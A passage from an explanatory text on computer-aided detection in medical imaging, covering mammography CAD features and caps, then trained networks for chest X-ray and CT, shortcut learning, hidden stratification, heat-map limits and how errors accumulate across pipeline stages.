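Normal tissue can also form radiating lines. Hologic says ImageChecker occasionally puts false marks on ducts that spread from the nipple, and on strands of tissue that appear to cross only because a mammogram flattens the breast into two dimensions.

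ImageChecker also compares images to look for findings that appear in both views of one breast or in only one of the two breasts. The software marks some large masses only because of the left–right comparison. It compares at most four images, and if a technologist has taken the same view several times, it uses the last one. Hologic therefore suggests that clinics that image a large breast in sections may want to take the section behind the nipple last.

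The results reflect the design. Vyborny and colleagues, cited by Sampat and colleagues, found that ImageChecker marked 86% of spiculated masses but only 53% of the others. Among the spiculated masses, it marked 94% of those that radiologists rated obvious, 70% of the medium ones and 52% of the subtle ones, though there were only 31 subtle masses. It did worse on architectural distortion, in which the tissue looks pulled towards a point with no visible mass. On 80 images of distortion, Baker and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 38% for ImageChecker and 21% for a rival, Second Look. Muralidhar and colleagues attribute the difference between lesion types to the method of outlining, measuring and classifying each lesion. This method suits calcifications, which stand out sharply, but is less effective for distortions, which vary more and may have no central density to outline.

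### From outline to score

The software next outlines each candidate, often by region growing, the same technique that finds the breast. It then calculates features from the outline. Area (A) is the number of pixels inside it multiplied by the area of one pixel. Contrast compares the average brightness inside (f) with that of the surroundings (b):

contrast = (f − b) / (f + b)

A mass with an average of 120 on a background of 100 has a contrast of 20 / 220, or 0.09. Circularity compares the area with the length of the outline, or perimeter (P):

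circularity = 4πA / P²

Circularity, calculated as 4π × area / perimeter², is 1 for a perfect circle and 0.79 for a square. It is about 0.2 for a spiky mass with an area of 100 mm² and a perimeter of 80 mm.

A feature measured from an outline is only as accurate as that outline. If region growing stops before it reaches the thin spikes of a spiculated cancer, the measured perimeter is too short, and the cancer scores as rounder and looks more benign than it is. Radiologists do not agree exactly on outlines, so developers have no perfect reference to match.

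Some features describe a whole cluster, such as the number of specks divided by the area of the box around them. These depend on finding the individual specks, and the Chicago group's detector found only about 40% of them on average (Nishikawa, Salfity and colleagues, 2003, *Detection of Calcifications Within a Medical Image*). Finding 8 specks out of 20 is enough to locate a cluster, but it gives the wrong count, and probably the wrong size and shape. For this reason the group had not merged its detection program with the one that classified clusters as malignant or benign.

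A classifier combines the features into one score. The simplest is a linear rule:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x values are the features and the w values are weights fitted to labelled examples. The software keeps a candidate if s exceeds the threshold. If the weight on circularity is negative, a rounder candidate gets a lower score, and anyone can read this from the formula.

A small neural network adds a layer in between. In Qualia's version, eight features feed 25 intermediate units, and each unit calculates

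yⱼ = tanh(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two output units combine the 25 results in the same way, one for "suspicious" and one for "not suspicious", and the software keeps the cluster if the first output exceeds the second by a set margin. The network has 250 weights, not counting any constants. Its developers had 978 mammograms with 57 cancerous regions and trained it on about half of the cancer detections, so fewer than 30 or so cancers helped to set all those weights.

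Qualia's detector found about 93% of the true clusters, with about 10 false clusters per image. The network then kept 93% of the true detections and removed 57% of the false ones, leaving about 86% of the true clusters and 4.3 false ones per image, or 17 for a woman with four images. The data were split randomly into training and test sets, so one view of a cancer could have been in the training set and another in the test set, which would make the results look better than they should.

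### Caps and settings

ImageChecker ranks the remaining candidates and limits how many it shows. For a standard set of four images, the 2008 version allows up to eight marks for calcifications, four for masses and four for places that have both. The cap keeps the screen readable, but it can hide a cancer that scored above the threshold if enough harmless candidates in the same examination scored higher.

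Clinics can choose among three operating points, separately for calcifications and for masses. Hologic measured them on 1,355 cancer cases and 445 normal ones:

| | Fewest marks | Balanced | Most sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification cases marked | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Mass cases marked | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| All cancer cases marked | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| False marks per healthy woman | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
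| Healthy women with no marks | 48.3% | 35.1% | 24.5% |

If five in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, switching from the strictest setting to the most sensitive one would, on average, mark one more cancer and add about 4,000 false marks for every 4,000 women screened. Radiologists would have noticed many of those extra cancers without the software. Hologic tested this version on its own collection of film mammograms but sold it for digital ones, so its performance on a clinic's images could differ.

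### MammoReader's benchmark

MammoReader's developers ran the software on 465 biopsy-confirmed cancer cases and 265 normal cases confirmed by follow-up. According to Innolitics, it marked at least one cancerous region in 89.3% of the cancer cases. Sensitivity was 91.0% when calcifications were the only sign and 87.4% for the remaining cases. On the normal cases, it placed an average of 0.83 marks per image, 0.71 of them for masses. The figures may slightly overstate performance, since sensitivity was 83% on a set of consecutive cancers that the company collected for its approval study.

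The software placed an average of 1.53 true marks per cancer case and 3.32 false marks per normal case. The average for true marks exceeds one because most cancers are visible in two views, and each view can be marked. Cancer cases had fewer false marks, 2.32 on average, because true marks counted toward the cap on marks.

In a screening clinic, these figures work out as follows. Among 1,000 women, five have cancer and 995 do not.

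- True marks: 5 × 1.53, or about 8.
- False marks on healthy women: 995 × 3.32, or about 3,300.
- False marks on women with cancer: 5 × 2.32, or about 12.

About one mark in 430 is on a cancer. Even in women who have cancer, only 40% of the marks are on the cancer, and clinics don't know in advance which women have it. If the radiologist has already found four of the five cancers, at most about two of the eight true marks are on the one not yet found.

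### Errors with a known cause

Many of these errors are stable. In the digitiser test, MammoReader's marks changed only because the manufacturer rescanned the films. The cause of an error is often a single rule or number, such as the minimum of three specks or the size of a filter. ImageChecker has an optional display that highlights the specks it counted or outlines the density it measured, which can help the radiologist find the cause. A radiologist who has seen a few triangles on calcified arteries can recognise the next one as a false mark.

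Muralidhar and colleagues conclude that radiologists can usually dismiss false marks quickly and without harm to patients. This is plausible for a single mark, but with 3,300 marks per 1,000 women, if radiologists wrongly accepted one in 100, up to 33 more healthy women would face further tests. In MammoReader's approval study, the recall rate was higher with the marks (18.1%) than without them (15.1%).

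ImageChecker's consistency is a problem when it misses a cancer. If the cancer looks much the same at the next screening, the software will probably miss it again, and so will every other copy, whereas a second radiologist would bring different habits to the same image. The software does not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, so it cannot detect that a faint density has grown since last year. Hologic's *Understanding R2 ImageChecker* (2008), the manual for the film version, states this limit and adds that the company had not established how well the software performs in women with breast implants. The software was also not designed to detect thickened skin or a nipple that has turned inwards.

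The software also has trouble with some of the same cancers that radiologists do. Hologic acknowledges that ImageChecker is less sensitive in dense tissue, which also hides cancers from people, and among the masses that Vyborny and colleagues tested, it missed the subtle ones most often. It could still find many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Birdwell and colleagues, cited by Muralidhar and colleagues, ran ImageChecker on earlier mammograms of women whose cancers had been missed at screening, and it marked 30 of 35 missed calcifications and 58 of 80 missed masses. In a clinic, though, those marks would appear among thousands of false ones.

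Even when engineers knew the cause of an error, fixing it could introduce others. Lowering k would catch fainter specks in mottled tissue but also let through more noise. Accepting radiating lines without a central mass more readily would find more distortions but also mark more ducts near the nipple. No threshold on a handful of measurements could separate the cancers from the harmless structures that resembled them.

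## Detection and diagnosis with trained networks

ImageChecker and its rivals were held back by their small sets of hand-picked features. A trained network instead learns its own features from labelled images, but its errors then depend largely on those images and their labels.

### How training works

Most networks in CAD are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN consists of small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, that slide across the image much like the difference-of-Gaussians filter. At each position the network multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights and adds up the results. The first layer applies dozens of filters, and each later layer filters the output of the one before it, so the deep layers respond to large and complicated patterns. DenseNet-121, which many chest X-ray studies use, has 121 layers and about seven million weights, compared with 250 weights in Qualia's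 mammography classifier.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used the common method of taking a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, here a DenseNet-121, and continuing its training on chest X-rays. Starting this way shortens the training and makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. They used 70% of the patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test, and kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same group.

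For each X-ray, the network produces a number p between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far p is from the label y, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease:

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

If the patient has pneumonia, the loss is 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 2.30 for an output of 0.1. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then adjusts every weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over many batches of images. Zech and colleagues stopped training after three passes through the data brought no improvement on the 10% they had set aside.

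The loss formula has no term for lungs or pneumonia, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, including one unrelated to the disease.

### Patches, labels and rare diseases

Zech and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, which keeps the calculation manageable. On a chest film 43 cm wide, each pixel then covers almost 2 mm, so a 6 mm nodule is about three pixels across. The same shrinking would make a typical microcalcification on a mammogram vanish. Developers can avoid this by cutting the image into patches at full resolution and training on those. But then somebody has to mark where the disease is in each training image, whereas a whole image needs only a label such as "pneumonia: yes". A patch also leaves out context such as the opposite breast.

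As in testing, the best label for a cancer is a biopsy result. But a cancer that nobody suspects is not biopsied, so its image is labelled healthy in the training set unless follow-up reveals the cancer, which can take years. Labels are much easier to get from radiologists' reports. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published 112,120 chest X-rays labelled by a program that applied hand-written rules to the reports. For X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand, trained a small text classifier on them and used it to label the rest of the 42,396 images. Such labels contain the radiologists' mistakes and omissions as well as the text program's.

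Disease is also rare. Only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays carry a pneumonia label, so a network that answered 0.012 every time would have an average loss of just 0.065 and would be useless. Developers can show the network the rare cases more often or change the loss. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a network for spotting chest drains, designed by an AI coding agent, that used a version called focal loss:

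loss = −α · (1 − q)^γ · ln q

Here q is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, γ reduces the loss on images that the network already gets right, and α sets the weight of each class. The drain detector used γ = 2 and α = 0.6, which by the usual convention gives images with a drain a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.4. Suppose it scores two images at 0.05, one with a drain and one without. The loss is 1.62 for the missed drain and 0.00005 for the correct answer, so one such miss adds as much loss as about 32,000 such negatives, compared with 58 under the ordinary loss. After this reweighting the scores no longer behave like probabilities, and somebody has to choose a threshold separately, which for the drain detector was 0.05.

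### What comes out

A network can return one score for the whole case, a box around the suspicious area, or a heat map that colours the regions that contributed most to the score. Some products combine these outputs. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes one of them, hChestXR, in use at a Turkish emergency department. It shows a coloured box with a confidence score from 1 to 100.

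Lung-CAD, which the FDA (2023) cleared for detecting over-inflated lungs, draws boxes labelled "Lung hyperinflation" on chest X-rays. Its maker, Imagen, tested it on 5,000 X-rays, 266 of which showed the condition. Sensitivity was 89.8%, specificity 89.4% and AUC 0.964. About two in three of the X-rays it flagged were false alarms, because the condition was uncommon.

### Siemens replaces its hand-designed features

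One product's record shows the change from hand-designed features to networks step by step. Siemens' syngo.CT Lung CAD marks solid lung nodules on chest CT. Version VC20, cleared in 2015, used hand-designed features and simple trained classifiers. Version VC30, cleared in March 2020, used networks for almost everything. The summary that Siemens gave the FDA, which Innolitics (2020) reproduces, compares them:

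| Step | VC20 | VC30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the lungs | Trace the edge slice by slice from starting points, then smooth and fill it | One network makes a rough outline; another outlines the left and right lungs |
| Find candidates | Calculate where brightness converges on a point, then apply a threshold | A network scores each block of the scan; coded steps filter the results |
| Measure candidates | Coded features such as curvature and attachment to the chest wall | A network calculates its own features from a patch around each candidate |
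| Accept or reject | Sort candidates into three groups and classify them by their features | Combine the network's score with the score from the search, then apply a threshold |

At every point in the scan, VC20 calculated the direction in which brightness increased fastest. Around a round nodule these directions all point inwards, while around a blood vessel they point inwards only from the sides, which gives a weaker response. An engineer could therefore explain why a nodule lying along a vessel was hard to find. VC30's network does the same job with learned filters, and an engineer who wants to know why it rejected a nodule can inspect only a long list of unnamed numbers.

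Siemens tested VC30 on scans without radiologists. It reported that VC30 was more sensitive than VC20, produced fewer false marks and placed its marks in "reasonably consistent" positions, but the public summary gives no figures. Siemens also extended the size range from 10 mm to 20 mm. The summary says deep learning had replaced the "fundamental technology" but calls the differences between the versions "minor in nature". Under the 510(k) route, Siemens had to show that the new version was equivalent to the old one, and the results support that on average. They cannot show which nodules VC20 found and VC30 missed, or whether those nodules had something in common.

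Siemens' next version, VD20, followed a year later. According to Innolitics, Siemens fixed a bug that cut off the tops or bottoms of the lungs. VC30 would have missed nodules in those parts because it never searched them, just as the older mammography software missed cancers outside the breast mask. Siemens also added another network to remove false marks on bony protrusions and in the colon, part of which can appear at the bottom of a chest scan. VD20 covered fainter nodules, scanners from other makers and concurrent reading. This time Siemens ran a reader study, in which 20 readers read 232 scans and detected nodules better with the software than without it.

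### Recognising the hospital

Networks can score well by learning something that merely accompanies the disease, which researchers call a shortcut. In the best-known experiment, published in 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

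The figure of 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals in the training data. On Mount Sinai's X-rays alone the AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH's alone it was 0.733. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH. In a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

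A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Heat maps showed that the letters technologists place on the image to mark left or right contributed strongly to its predictions, but many other parts of the image did too.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share with pneumonia. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the two hospitals. When the rate at one hospital was about ten times that at the other, the network did better on X-rays from those two hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia.

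The 2021 Italian study *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most published networks used X-rays of children aged 1 to 5 from a public collection as their examples without COVID-19, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A network could therefore separate the two groups by the size of the ribcage. DeGrave and colleagues later showed that COVID-19 networks could rely on such differences instead of signs of disease, according to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*.

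A network can also fail less obviously at a new hospital, when it still ranks patients well but its threshold no longer fits. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH X-rays and tested it on others from Stanford and Hanoi. Its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose in Hanoi. But at the threshold chosen on NIH images, its sensitivity to fluid in the lungs (oedema) dropped from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it flagged one of 121 cases even though its AUC for oedema was still above 0.82.

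Commercial products can shift in the same direction, though less dramatically. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) reports that a product for detecting blood clots in the lungs had a sensitivity of 86.8%, compared with 94.9% in its FDA submission, and a specificity of 99.1%, compared with 90.1%. One would expect both changes if scores were generally lower than in the original test, but a different mix of patients could also explain them.

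### The chest drain

Shortcuts can also go unnoticed in a single hospital's data. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors treat it with a drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH X-rays and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain.

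The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. The software did worst on patients without a drain, who needed it most.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several kinds of case, and good results on the common kinds hide poor results on the rare ones. This can happen even when the network has not learned a shortcut. A network for detecting hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures but 90.0% on the 38 that were subtle. Subtle fractures are also the ones a tired doctor is most likely to miss.

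The researchers tried three ways of finding such groups. First, a radiologist can label the subtypes in the test set beforehand, which is laborious and catches only the subtypes that somebody thought of. Second, a radiologist can review the errors, which is how the drain problem was found. Third, a program can group the images by the network's internal numbers and compare the groups' error rates. This worked for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It did not separate the subtypes well on X-rays of bones and joints.

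Newer networks show the same weakness, but its size varies. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six networks that had learned from X-rays paired with written reports. Five did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth detected pneumothorax no better than chance. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) took one of the five, trained a new final layer on the NIH X-rays, and found a small gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

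Both studies used a program to label drains in the X-rays without pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found a drain in three labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but wrong drain labels could distort the measured gap in either direction.

Current products differ widely in how many pneumothoraces they find in tests. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) reports sensitivities between 54.3% and 92.5% for nine products tested on the same 394 X-rays. Without a breakdown by pneumothorax size or the presence of a chest drain, readers cannot tell from such figures which patients the weaker products would miss.

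The choice of patients also limits what a test can show. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* reports a Japanese test of one product on patients X-rayed lying down. All the patients also had a CT scan, which gives a trustworthy reference standard but probably selected sicker patients than usual. The results may therefore not hold in routine practice or for other products. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* reports a two-country test of another product, which was strongest on conspicuous findings such as pneumothorax and fractures and weaker on subtle or diffuse ones. Like ImageChecker, it was weakest on findings that radiologists also tend to miss.

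### Labels that are wrong

A developer can check every label on the 57 cancerous regions in Qualia's data, but nobody checks every label on the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH collection. Pedersen and colleagues found a uniform grey image and impossible patient ages in that collection. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, they found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

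A few absurd images do little harm, but consistently wrong labels do more because the network learns the error. MURA, a public set of X-rays of the arm from shoulder to fingers, labels each case only as normal or abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that when a radiologist re-examined a sample, 92% of the cases with fractures had been labelled abnormal, but only 60% of those with worn joints had. Radiologists often don't report ordinary wear, so the network was trained to treat the other 40% as normal. Its AUC was 0.76 on worn joints and 0.98 on X-rays showing metal implants or other hardware. The labels are probably only part of the reason, because worn joints are also harder to see.

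Wrong labels also make test results unreliable. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the network's average AUC on ten findings was 0.829 at the NIH, whose images it was trained on, and 0.893 in Hanoi. Networks rarely do better on images from a new site. The researchers think this happened because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while the NIH labels came from report text. Some of the network's apparent errors on the NIH images may have been correct answers.

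### Differences between groups of patients

Sourget and colleagues also compared their six networks' results by age, sex and race on a large American set of chest X-rays. They found clear gaps between age groups and smaller ones between the sexes and between racial groups, except for Asian patients, whose results were sometimes much better and sometimes much worse. There were few Asian patients with each disease, so chance could explain this variation. The results for patients aged 18 to 25 could also be due to chance, for the same reason.

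The networks' internal numbers also contain information about the patient's sex, age and race. Sourget and colleagues trained small classifiers on those numbers alone, and the best type reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97 for sex, 0.77 to 0.84 for age and 0.67 to 0.80 for race. The researchers point out that this does not prove that the networks use the information to detect disease. But Zech and colleagues' experiment suggests that if a disease were much more common in one group in the training data, a network could raise its score for everyone in that group, and would then tend to miss the disease in the others.

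Measuring such gaps takes a lot of data. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, a tester needs roughly 250 patients with the disease in each group. If one X-ray in 100 shows the disease, that means about 25,000 X-rays per group. Patients' age and sex are also often missing from the records. In the Hanoi test set, the image files recorded sex for 1,254 of the 3,000 patients and age for only 468. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures often concentrate in particular technical, anatomical or demographic groups, and that developers do not always have the information needed to identify those groups.

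### Why heat maps do not expose these faults

Many developers offer heat maps as a safeguard. If the map highlights the letter "L" in the corner of the film, the reader will see that something is wrong. Heat maps can expose crude shortcuts like this one, but the way they work limits them.

In a network like DenseNet-121, the last convolutional layer divides the image into a coarse grid, 7 × 7 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. At each square (i, j) it holds a set of numbers Aₖ(i, j), one for each learned feature k. The network averages each feature over the 49 squares and adds up the averages with weights wₖ. Apart from a constant, the score is therefore

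score = Σₖ wₖ · [average of Aₖ over all squares] = average over all squares of M(i, j)

where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) is the basic type of heat map, called a class activation map. The score is simply the average of the map. A grid with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 gives the same score as one with 2, 2, 2 and 2. The map shows how the score is spread over the image, but it is no independent check on whether the score is right. Each square is also large. On a film 43 cm wide it covers about 6 cm, so it can contain both a chest drain and the edge of the collapsed lung beside it.

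Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the hottest point of a network's heat map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. On 520 findings from Stanford, it did so 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Radiologists asked to mark a single point placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time.

They then tested whether the map could be used to tell when a particular answer was wrong. For each of more than 300,000 decisions per network, they calculated how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. If maps exposed shortcuts, they should have been less concentrated on the chest when the answer was wrong. On the NIH images, this measure separated the DenseNet's correct flags from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.484, no better than chance. The distance between the network's score and the threshold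 did better, with an AUC of 0.646.

Adding the map to the score did not improve the detection of wrong flags by more than 0.011 at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made detection worse for the DenseNet. Flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong on the NIH images but more likely to be right in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital was backwards at another. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were false. Keeping only the half with scores furthest above the threshold reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

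The test measured how concentrated the map was on the chest as a whole, so it could not detect a map that highlighted a drain inside the chest. A radiologist might notice this, but a drain next to a collapsed lung looks like a sensible place for the colour to fall. Clues spread thinly over the whole image, like many of those that identified the hospital, produce no striking spot.

### Foundation models and many findings at once

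Until recently, developers usually trained a separate network for each product. Some now start with a foundation model, a large network that they train on many images for general purposes and then adapt to particular tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, as one of the first chest X-ray detection products built this way. DeepHealth designed the model to make adding new findings faster. Imaging Technology News reports that the same model already runs in the company's European product, which analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

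The final step needs far fewer labelled examples, which matters most for rare diseases. Some models need none, including the six that Sourget and colleagues tested, which can compare an X-ray with phrases such as "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" and report which fits better. With this method, the best model, MedCLIP, had an average AUC of 0.83 over six conditions, and the worst had 0.54. For three of the models, including MedCLIP, almost all the probabilities were near 0.5, so a model could rank X-rays well even though its probabilities were of little use to a doctor.

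These are research models, and DeepHealth's may behave differently. But the drain results show that training on large collections does not by itself remove shortcuts. A fault in the shared part of a foundation model can also affect every finding built on it, in every hospital that uses the model.

False marks also add up when a product looks for many findings, whether or not it uses a foundation model. Suppose software checks for 14 unrelated conditions, each with a specificity of 95%. A healthy person has a 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, chance of getting no false mark, so about half of all healthy people would get at least one. With 100 conditions, each would need a specificity of about 99.9% to leave 90% of healthy people unmarked. Aidoc wants First Read, its report-drafting tool, to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Real findings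 tend to occur together, so the problem is somewhat smaller than this calculation suggests.

Broad products are also harder to test. Qure.ai's qXR-Detect sorts its findings into six categories, including lung, bone and hardware, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*. Qure.ai trained it on about 2.5 million X-rays. In its reader study, 18 doctors read 301 cases, and their average AUC rose from 0.847 to 0.872 with the software, according to Innolitics. With only 301 cases across six categories and normal X-rays, a rare condition may have appeared just a few times. The average could rise even if the software made doctors worse at detecting findings in one category.

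Commercial products can differ widely in how well they detect a single finding. Hall (2026) reports in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* that Maiter and colleagues ran seven commercial chest X-ray products on 5,235 patients at one British centre, 72 of whom had a visible lung cancer. The least sensitive product detected 15 of the 72 cancers (20.8%), and the most sensitive detected 56 (77.8%). Specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%. The products often disagreed about the same patient. Different thresholds probably explain some of the variation, and all the X-rays came from one machine, which may have suited some products better than others.

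When one network detects several findings, retraining its shared layers to catch more small nodules can also change its results for fractures or fluid, and the developer would have to retest each finding to find out whether they had changed. qXR-Detect's clearance includes a plan, agreed with the FDA in advance, for later changes to its algorithm.

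## Systems that combine trained networks with fixed rules

Most products that contain trained networks also contain ordinary code. A network may find the lung nodule or the blocked artery, but code usually prepares the scan, discards some findings, measures the others and compares the measurements with fixed limits. An error in either the network or the code can affect the steps that follow.

Fixed rules remain in use mainly where a quantity already has an agreed definition. The Siemens product described in Innolitics' *AI-Rad Companion (Pulmonary)* finds the parts of each lung lobe whose density is below a preset number of Hounsfield units, a common way to look for emphysema. Anyone with the scan and the threshold can repeat that calculation. According to Innolitics, the product also measures the nodules that syngo.CT Lung CAD has found, assigns each to a lobe and compares it with earlier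 scans. It cannot measure a nodule that Lung CAD has missed.

Organ outlining has moved from fixed rules to trained networks. Healthy lung measures roughly −850 HU and the chest wall about 40 HU, so a cut-off between the two separates them. But pneumonia can fill part of the lung with fluid, which is about as dense as the chest wall. The cut-off then excludes that part from the lung outline, and the software never searches it. For version VD30 of Lung CAD, cleared in July 2023, Siemens trained a network to outline the five lobes and included scans of patients with other diseases to make it more robust.

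### From candidate to mark

In VD30, as in VC30, code connects the network that searches the lungs with the one that checks the candidates. Several neighbouring points on the same nodule usually score highly, so the code keeps only the highest-scoring point in each neighbourhood.

The surviving candidates then pass through two filters. One is a network that deletes candidates in the colon. The other uses three networks, each of which analyzes a different slice through the candidate, and they vote on whether it is a bony protrusion. Either filter can delete a candidate on its own, so each added filter removes some false marks but may also remove some nodules.

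Suppose the search finds 98% of nodules, the classifier keeps 95% of those it receives, and the filters keep 93% of the rest. The share that reaches the screen is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.866

Of 1,000 nodules, the search misses 20, the classifier drops 49 and the filters drop 65, which leaves 866. Each stage loses at most 7% of the nodules that reach it, but together they lose 13.4%.

The multiplication is exact if the developer tested each stage only on nodules that the previous stage had passed. If the developer tested every stage on all the nodules, the total depends on how much the stages' misses overlap. It is 86.6% if the misses are independent, 93% if they overlap completely and 86% if they never overlap. Small, faint nodules are probably hard for every stage, so the true figure is likely somewhat above 86.6%, but only a test of the whole chain can establish it.

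Developers accept these losses because the same stages remove false marks. If the search produces 40 false candidates per scan, a classifier that removes 90% of them leaves four, and filters that remove half of those leave two. Without the filters, the product would mark up to 65 more of the 1,000 nodules, but it would also show four false marks per scan instead of two.

### The solid-only mode

VD30 also has a "solid-only" mode that hides non-solid nodules, which look like a faint haze on the scan, and fully calcified nodules. A network sorts nodules into solid and non-solid. Hand-written rules then label some of the solid nodules as fully calcified, using measurements taken along rays cast through the image.

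According to Innolitics, Siemens compared VD30 with VD20 on 712 scans, 412 of which contained a total of 929 nodules. In solid-only mode, VD30 made significantly fewer false marks per patient, and its sensitivity was "not inferior". Siemens did not publish the sensitivity figures, the margin for "not inferior" or the number of nodules that the mode hid. The mode only removes marks, so it cannot find more nodules than VD30 does without it. The count of false marks also depends on the reference standard. In 145 of the scans, a nodule counted as real only if at least 9 of 18 readers had accepted it, so a mark on a nodule that eight readers had accepted would have counted as false.

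Hiding non-solid nodules is medically risky because some of them are cancers. Vital Images gave that reason for adding a tool to measure them to its own product, described in Innolitics' *Lung Analysis Software* (2015). In that product, the user selects the nodule and decides whether it is solid. VD30 classifies nodules itself, and a radiologist who sees no mark cannot tell whether the software found nothing or found a nodule and hid it.

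Such a rule can hide many findings if the images change, as happened when AVIEW LCS labelled nodules on sharp-kernel scans as calcified. VD30 similarly uses networks for the search and rules for calcium. Siemens did not report results separately for each kernel, so it is unclear whether VD30 has the same weakness.

### Diameter, volume and growth

After finding a nodule, many products measure it. For a round nodule of diameter d, the volume is

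V = πd³ / 6

A spherical nodule 6 mm in diameter has a volume of 113 mm³, and a 7 mm one has a volume of 180 mm³. Measuring the 6 mm nodule as 7 mm overstates its diameter by 17% and its volume by 59%, because volume is proportional to the cube of the diameter.

Software estimates how fast a nodule is growing from two scans taken t days apart:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(V₂ / V₁)

If the software measures an unchanged nodule as 6 mm on the first scan and 7 mm on a second scan 90 days later, the calculated doubling time is 90 × 0.693 / 0.462, or 135 days. Screening guidelines commonly treat a doubling time under about 400 days as suspicious, so the error could lead to a biopsy of a harmless nodule. If the scans were a year apart, the same error would give a doubling time of 547 days, which would be less alarming.

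The error has this effect only if it differs between the scans. Software that reads every nodule 1 mm too large would measure an unchanged 6 mm nodule as 7 mm both times and report no growth. A change of kernel, slice thickness or software version between scans is therefore riskier than a constant bias. The average change of 0.27 mm that Soliman measured between soft and sharp kernels would add 14% to the measured volume of a 6 mm nodule. If the scans were 90 days apart, the nodule would appear to be doubling in volume about every 470 days.

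InferRead Lung CT.AI, which the FDA (2025) cleared in May 2025, finds nodules with a network, measures their diameter, volume and density, matches them with those on an earlier scan, and labels each one as increased, decreased, new, disappeared or unchanged. In a test on 206 pairs of nodules, it matched 97.0% correctly, and 93.8% when the scans were 12 to 24 months apart. If the system fails to match an old nodule, it could label that nodule as new. Physicians can correct a match by hand. The maker, Infervision, published the accuracy of the matching, but not the accuracy of the growth labels or how much a nodule must change to be labeled "increased" rather than "unchanged".

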